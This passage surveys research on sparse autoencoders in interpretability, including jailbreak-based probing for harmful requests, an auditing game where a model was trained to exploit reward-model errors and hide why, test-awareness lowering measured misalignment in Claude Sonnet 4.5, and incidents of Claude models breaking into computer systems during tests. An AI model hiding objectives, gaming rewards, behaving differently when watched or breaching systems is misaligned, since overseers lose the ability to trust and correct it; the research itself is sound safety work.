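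Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, never overlapped by more than 15%, so similarity between the texts doesn't fully explain the agreement.

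The boldest prediction about splitting is that a parent feature that disappears at a medium dictionary size should come back at a larger one, if the larger dictionary has room for both the parent and its children. The researchers found examples, including a feature for words starting with "a" that got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest one, 128. This suggests the splitting came mainly from too low an L0, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument.

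### Where the two sides measure different things

The figures on stability look contradictory, but the comparisons behind them differ a lot:

| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start, Llama 3 8B | As few as 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Random start, Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Random start, Pythia-70M, $k = 256$ | 3.4% |
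| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 features or any larger size, embedding models | About 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts, embedding models | 26–59% |

The most important difference is that Peng and colleagues asked how many of a small dictionary's features survive in a large one, while Leask and colleagues mainly asked what the large one's additional features are. About 2,900 of the small dictionary's 4,096 features survived, making up only 2% of the largest dictionary. Those features could all be atoms even if most of the other 98% were combinations like "blue square".

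The studies also differed in L0, which was about 35 to 44 in all of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, while Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. An embedding model summarises a text in one vector, so its features may behave differently from those in the middle of a model that predicts the next token. Nobody has yet shown that the 70% figure holds for the models in which researchers trace circuits.

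Both sides agree that common features are more reliable. Peng and colleagues found that features active on more texts were more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were mostly rare. A researcher could reasonably trust a circuit more if it is made of common features that reappear in several runs.

But reappearing doesn't make a feature correct, because every run minimises the same loss. If the penalty rewards building "starts with S" into "short", it will do so from any starting point, and the absorbed feature will look stable. Peng and colleagues' theorem for parents and children allows for this, because it guarantees that features are active at the right times but not that they have the right directions. An attribution graph depends on those directions, which determine what one feature contributes to another.

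### Error that remains, and concepts that are not single directions

The reconstruction error of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs fell more and more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features reduced the error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it by only 6%. If SAEs were only missing rare features, making them larger should eventually remove the error.

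In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this leftover error. That half could come from missing features, which larger dictionaries might still capture. The other half hardly shrank as the dictionaries grew. SAEs also did worse when trained on this half than on the first, which suggests that it doesn't consist only of features that a larger dictionary would capture.

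Some of the difficulty may come from concepts that don't fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. In GPT-2, they found the weekday circle through a cluster of SAE features that together traced it out. In larger models, moving an activation around the circle changed the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. One feature per day would describe the seven points well enough, but it wouldn't show that the model can count forward by moving around the circle.

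An SAE has more trouble finding a stable set of features for a continuous quantity. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(180°/N)$, for a point halfway between two of them. That is 0.146 for 8 directions, 0.038 for 16 and 0.010 for 32. A larger dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, so the features keep splitting and there is no correct number of them. If the SAE could use two features at a time, it could represent every point exactly with just four directions (up, down, left and right), but none of the four would mean anything alone.

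In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines at the right place in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The model represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The researchers found features that each covered a stretch of the curve, and attention heads that turned the curve to compare the count with the line width. The features were a useful starting point, but the mechanism is much simpler to explain in terms of the curve.

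### Other units

Some researchers therefore use small subspaces as units. A subspace can hold several related numbers, so a circle would count as one unit with two coordinates instead of a long list of features. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention several methods for finding subspaces or curved structures. Gerasimov and colleagues' results give another reason to try this, since subspaces reappeared between runs when individual features did not. But someone then has to work out what happens inside each subspace.

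*Parameter decomposition* starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Researchers including Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey introduced a version in 2025 that splits the weights into parts that add up to the original, using as few parts as possible on any one input. Because the parts are made of the weights the model computes with, they should describe what the model does and not just what its activations contain. The method also doesn't assume that a concept is a single direction. It was first tested on toy models with known answers, and it is much harder to run than an SAE.

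A third approach is to train the language model itself to be sparse. Leo Gao and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2025 by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which gave small circuits that people could inspect. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limited how many neurons are active at once. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but uses only 8 of them on each token. On a test of automated neuron descriptions, where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons alone reproduced the model's prediction.

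Researchers can use sparse models, whose units are known, to test methods meant for the models people already use, though sparse models can't explain those models. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They compared what each neuron adds to the residual stream with the closest direction each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. Even with the correct settings, the SAE recovered the layer's units only roughly. The transcoder, which imitates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing its output, did considerably better.

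## Whether SAE features beat simpler methods on practical tasks

Korznikov and colleagues could measure how well an SAE recovered a sparse model's units because they knew what the units were. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, but practical tasks offer an indirect test. For example, researchers can measure how well an SAE detects harmful requests without knowing those features. In most such tests, simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept that researchers chose in advance. SAEs have a better record of finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

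### Why usefulness counts as evidence

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that included Conmy and Nanda, explained why they had started testing SAEs on practical tasks. They hoped SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They reasoned that a tool that will one day be good enough for such problems should already make something new possible. They therefore wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and that had an objective score, and a fair comparison with well-built alternatives. Even if the SAE had only come close to those alternatives, they would have seen a reason to keep improving it, as long as it worked in a clearly different way.

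A single result is weak evidence either way, because it may depend on how well the chosen task happens to suit SAEs. Smith and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

### Linear probes and differences of means

The main alternatives learn a direction from labelled examples. To find a *difference-in-means* direction, a researcher collects activations on texts that contain a concept ($H^+$) and texts that don't ($H^-$), then subtracts one average from the other:

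$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

The dot product of $w$ with a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activation steers the model towards the concept.

A *linear probe* also gives each activation a score, $w \cdot h + c$, but training adjusts $w$ and $c$ to separate the two groups as well as possible. The resulting direction $w$ can differ from the difference of means. Suppose a concept raises two numbers in the activation by 1 each, but the second number also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The difference of means is (1, 1), which matches the concept's effect on the activation. A trained probe gives most weight to the first number, which is a more reliable sign of the concept. So the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering.

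A *k-sparse SAE probe* bases its score on only $k$ features. Its relation to an ordinary probe follows from splitting the activation into features and error:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

An ordinary probe is a weighted sum of all the features, plus a contribution from the reconstruction error. The SAE probe drops the error and all but $k$ of the features, and learns new weights for those that remain. This discards information, but it might help the probe do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental cues in the training data.

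### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested that idea on prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals, and they counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. The researchers also put harmful text inside innocent instructions, for example by asking how many words it contained, and labelled the result harmless. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To see how well they generalised, the researchers changed both the sources of the prompts and the tricks:

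| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that only look harmful, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role plays, the "AIM" prompt, a suffix found by an algorithm | "Evil confidant", another published jailbreak |
| Innocent instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

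They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 4,046 training prompts, the linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar ones, where it ranked the harmless prompt higher in about one pair in a thousand.

The best single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs lacked chat-specific features because their training data didn't include the model's own replies, so they trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

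Some of the loss comes from the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error evidently contains information that helps the probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, not all of which are flaws in the SAE. The dictionary may lack the right directions or have learned them badly, which better training might fix. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on the labellers' values, but then it's surprising that a linear probe generalises so well. Or the dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones.

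The SAE also helped reveal a flaw in the dataset, a benefit that the scores don't reflect. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

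### Probing under difficult conditions

A linear probe is hard to beat when it has plenty of clean data, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025, co-written by Nanda) tested SAE probes on many datasets under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as small training sets or wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with enough datasets, any reasonable method will win a few by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a combination of several ordinary methods improved results, and found no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues, summarising this work, say that the SAE probes had an advantage only with badly corrupted labels and possibly with very little data.

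Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs are uniquely good at finding faults in datasets. One SAE feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as a standard dataset's official labels, which shows how noisy those labels were. But ordinary probes could reveal similar problems when the researchers looked at which passages of general text activated them most strongly, and the same method might have found the question marks.

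*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared after enough work on the baseline. The researchers also warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

How an SAE probe compares with a linear probe depends partly on which tokens each one reads. A concept may appear anywhere in a text, so an SAE probe that takes each feature's highest activation across all the tokens can easily beat a linear probe that reads only the last one. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes of this kind in detecting requests related to biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a linear probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that combining tokens made little difference,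 probably because the model gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported good results for SAE classifiers on Gemma models, against baselines that read only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that combining tokens can't by itself explain why Gallifant and Kantamneni's studies disagree, since both examined it. Finding the cause would require matching their models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

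### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, using 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 positive training examples, and the model to be steered wrote 72 negative ones. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative could be a text about banks that lend money.

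For steering, a language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \frac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. So a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question, which would have counted as a success on the word lists in Conmy and Nanda's 2024 steering test. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

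Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-in-means was among the best for detection. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also tried picking the SAE feature that best separated the labelled training examples, so that the SAE could use the same data as the other methods.

The benchmark took its concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, which should have helped SAEs, since each concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. But if a description was wrong, the SAE lost points because of the label, not the feature's direction. Better labels improve SAE steering, though later work still found it slightly worse than prompting. SAEs avoid the need for labelled data, but this saves little money. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, or less than one cent for 144.

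CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, tests whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a plain difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 on the combined measure, compared with 42.3 for the SAE version of the same method. But the plain direction was applied at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, so some of the gap may come from the choice of layer rather than from the SAE.

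SAEs have had some success at controlling model behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code, and the SAEs beat the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider this task somewhat niche and the concept simple enough for an SAE to capture easily.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a more important test, from Anthropic's safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than ordinary steering vectors here, though many researchers had hoped SAEs would supply cleaner directions.

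Individual neurons can also be used in place of SAE features, without labels or training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

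### The case for discovery

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the probing experiments don't test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept and no error term, might not give probes that generalise better. The experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and Marks thought the case for that was weak to begin with. In a fairer test, a person would use the features' meanings to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

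Another participant in the same discussion argued that labelled data gives the linear probe a built-in advantage. Suppose the model's own concept agrees with the benchmark's definition of "harmful intent" 98% of the time. A linear probe will learn the benchmark's definition, while an SAE might correctly find the model's concept and score lower for it, even though the model's concept is the one that matters for predicting the model's behaviour.

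In a reply, the DeepMind side agreed that the probing study was only one reason for the team's loss of confidence, but said it was still relevant. They argued that if SAEs are worth having for practical reasons, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. A slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts.

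Both sides largely agree that SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Researchers who already know the concept can collect examples and train a probe on exactly the right distinction, while those who don't know what to look for can't label examples but can still read through a list of active features. Nanda and colleagues say SAEs have helped to find signs that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and evidence that models plan ahead.

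Marks also sees a use for SAE features when the concept is known but no available data isolates it. One example is SHIFT, which removes an unwanted gender cue from a classifier. Deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, and Marks accepts that this is a reason to be less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Another participant doubted that researchers would often lack data that isolates the concept, since those willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into making better data.

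### An audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which investigators looked for an objective that the organisers had secretly trained into a model. The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The organisers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

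Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. The best-performing team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher prompted the model with a description of the assistant as an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. One feature led to the training documents about the errors of reward models.

The prompt and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, and an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, found the documents from the same prompt as well as the SAE did. The SAE's result therefore doesn't show that it extracted something the model was hiding, although it seemed to at first.

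The SAE did better when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. If the model has put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for that recipe only finds other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors as well as cooking. Turning the reward-model error features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which a search of the documents can't show.

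This is a good example of what SAEs can add, but the game doesn't show how often they would be needed. The one team that failed was also the only one without access to the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from everything else. In a real audit, a small set of documents may not explain the whole problem. Anthropic concluded that it still didn't know whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Neurons may also be useful in audits, since Shone and Dunlap report that comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

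### One list of features for a whole reply

Discovery also depends on a list of features short enough to read, but an ordinary SAE gives a separate list for every token, and many of the features concern grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic published preliminary work by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on *turn-averaged* SAEs. Their method averages the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trains an SAE on the averages, so each turn gets a single list. If 50 features are active at a time, a 300-token reply would give 50 features to read instead of 15,000.

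To compare turn-averaged SAEs with ordinary ones, the researchers trained one of each on real chatbot conversations, using activations from halfway through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the conversation would want to know.

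They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two SAEs in two ways:

- *Coverage*: which list of features gives the more complete description of a turn? The judge preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time.
- *Discrimination*: can the judge use the features to pick out the right turn from ten? It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

Ordinary features often identify specific words from the turn, which makes the turn easy to recognise but doesn't necessarily explain what happened in it. The turn-averaged list is therefore probably more useful for a first look, though it loses detail. But both tests compare one SAE with another, so they don't show that either is better than giving the conversation to a language model and asking what went wrong.

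### Changes of priority at DeepMind and Anthropic

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that the DeepMind team would make SAE research a lower priority. Besides their own results, they cited other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, as well as known faults such as feature absorption. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't consider them useless. They also doubted that related methods, including transcoders, would transform interpretability soon, if ever. They recommended that anyone continuing this research study why SAEs fail instead of trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

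In December 2025, Nanda, Conmy and colleagues explained their team's broader change of direction. Reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer its main goal, and it now chose problems for their importance to AI safety and tried the simplest methods first. They wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on metrics whose practical meaning was unclear, and would have learned faster by testing SAEs on real tasks. They called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but said that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. They remained enthusiastic about SAE research aimed at tasks like the auditing game, and advised anyone who already has cross-layer transcoders for a model to treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

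Anthropic's interpretability team, which did more than any other to popularise SAEs, announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

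Lindsey's reasons mainly concern what safety work now needs. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also needs to explain past incidents, such as Claude models breaking into real computer systems during tests. SAEs could help with both, but the evidence so far suggests using linear probes to monitor for a known problem and SAEs to look for an unexpected cause.

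Cammarata, at Goodfire, also wants to move on from SAEs but draws a different conclusion about the goal of understanding whole networks. He thinks that if neurons are already readable, this goal is more achievable than most of the field had come to believe.
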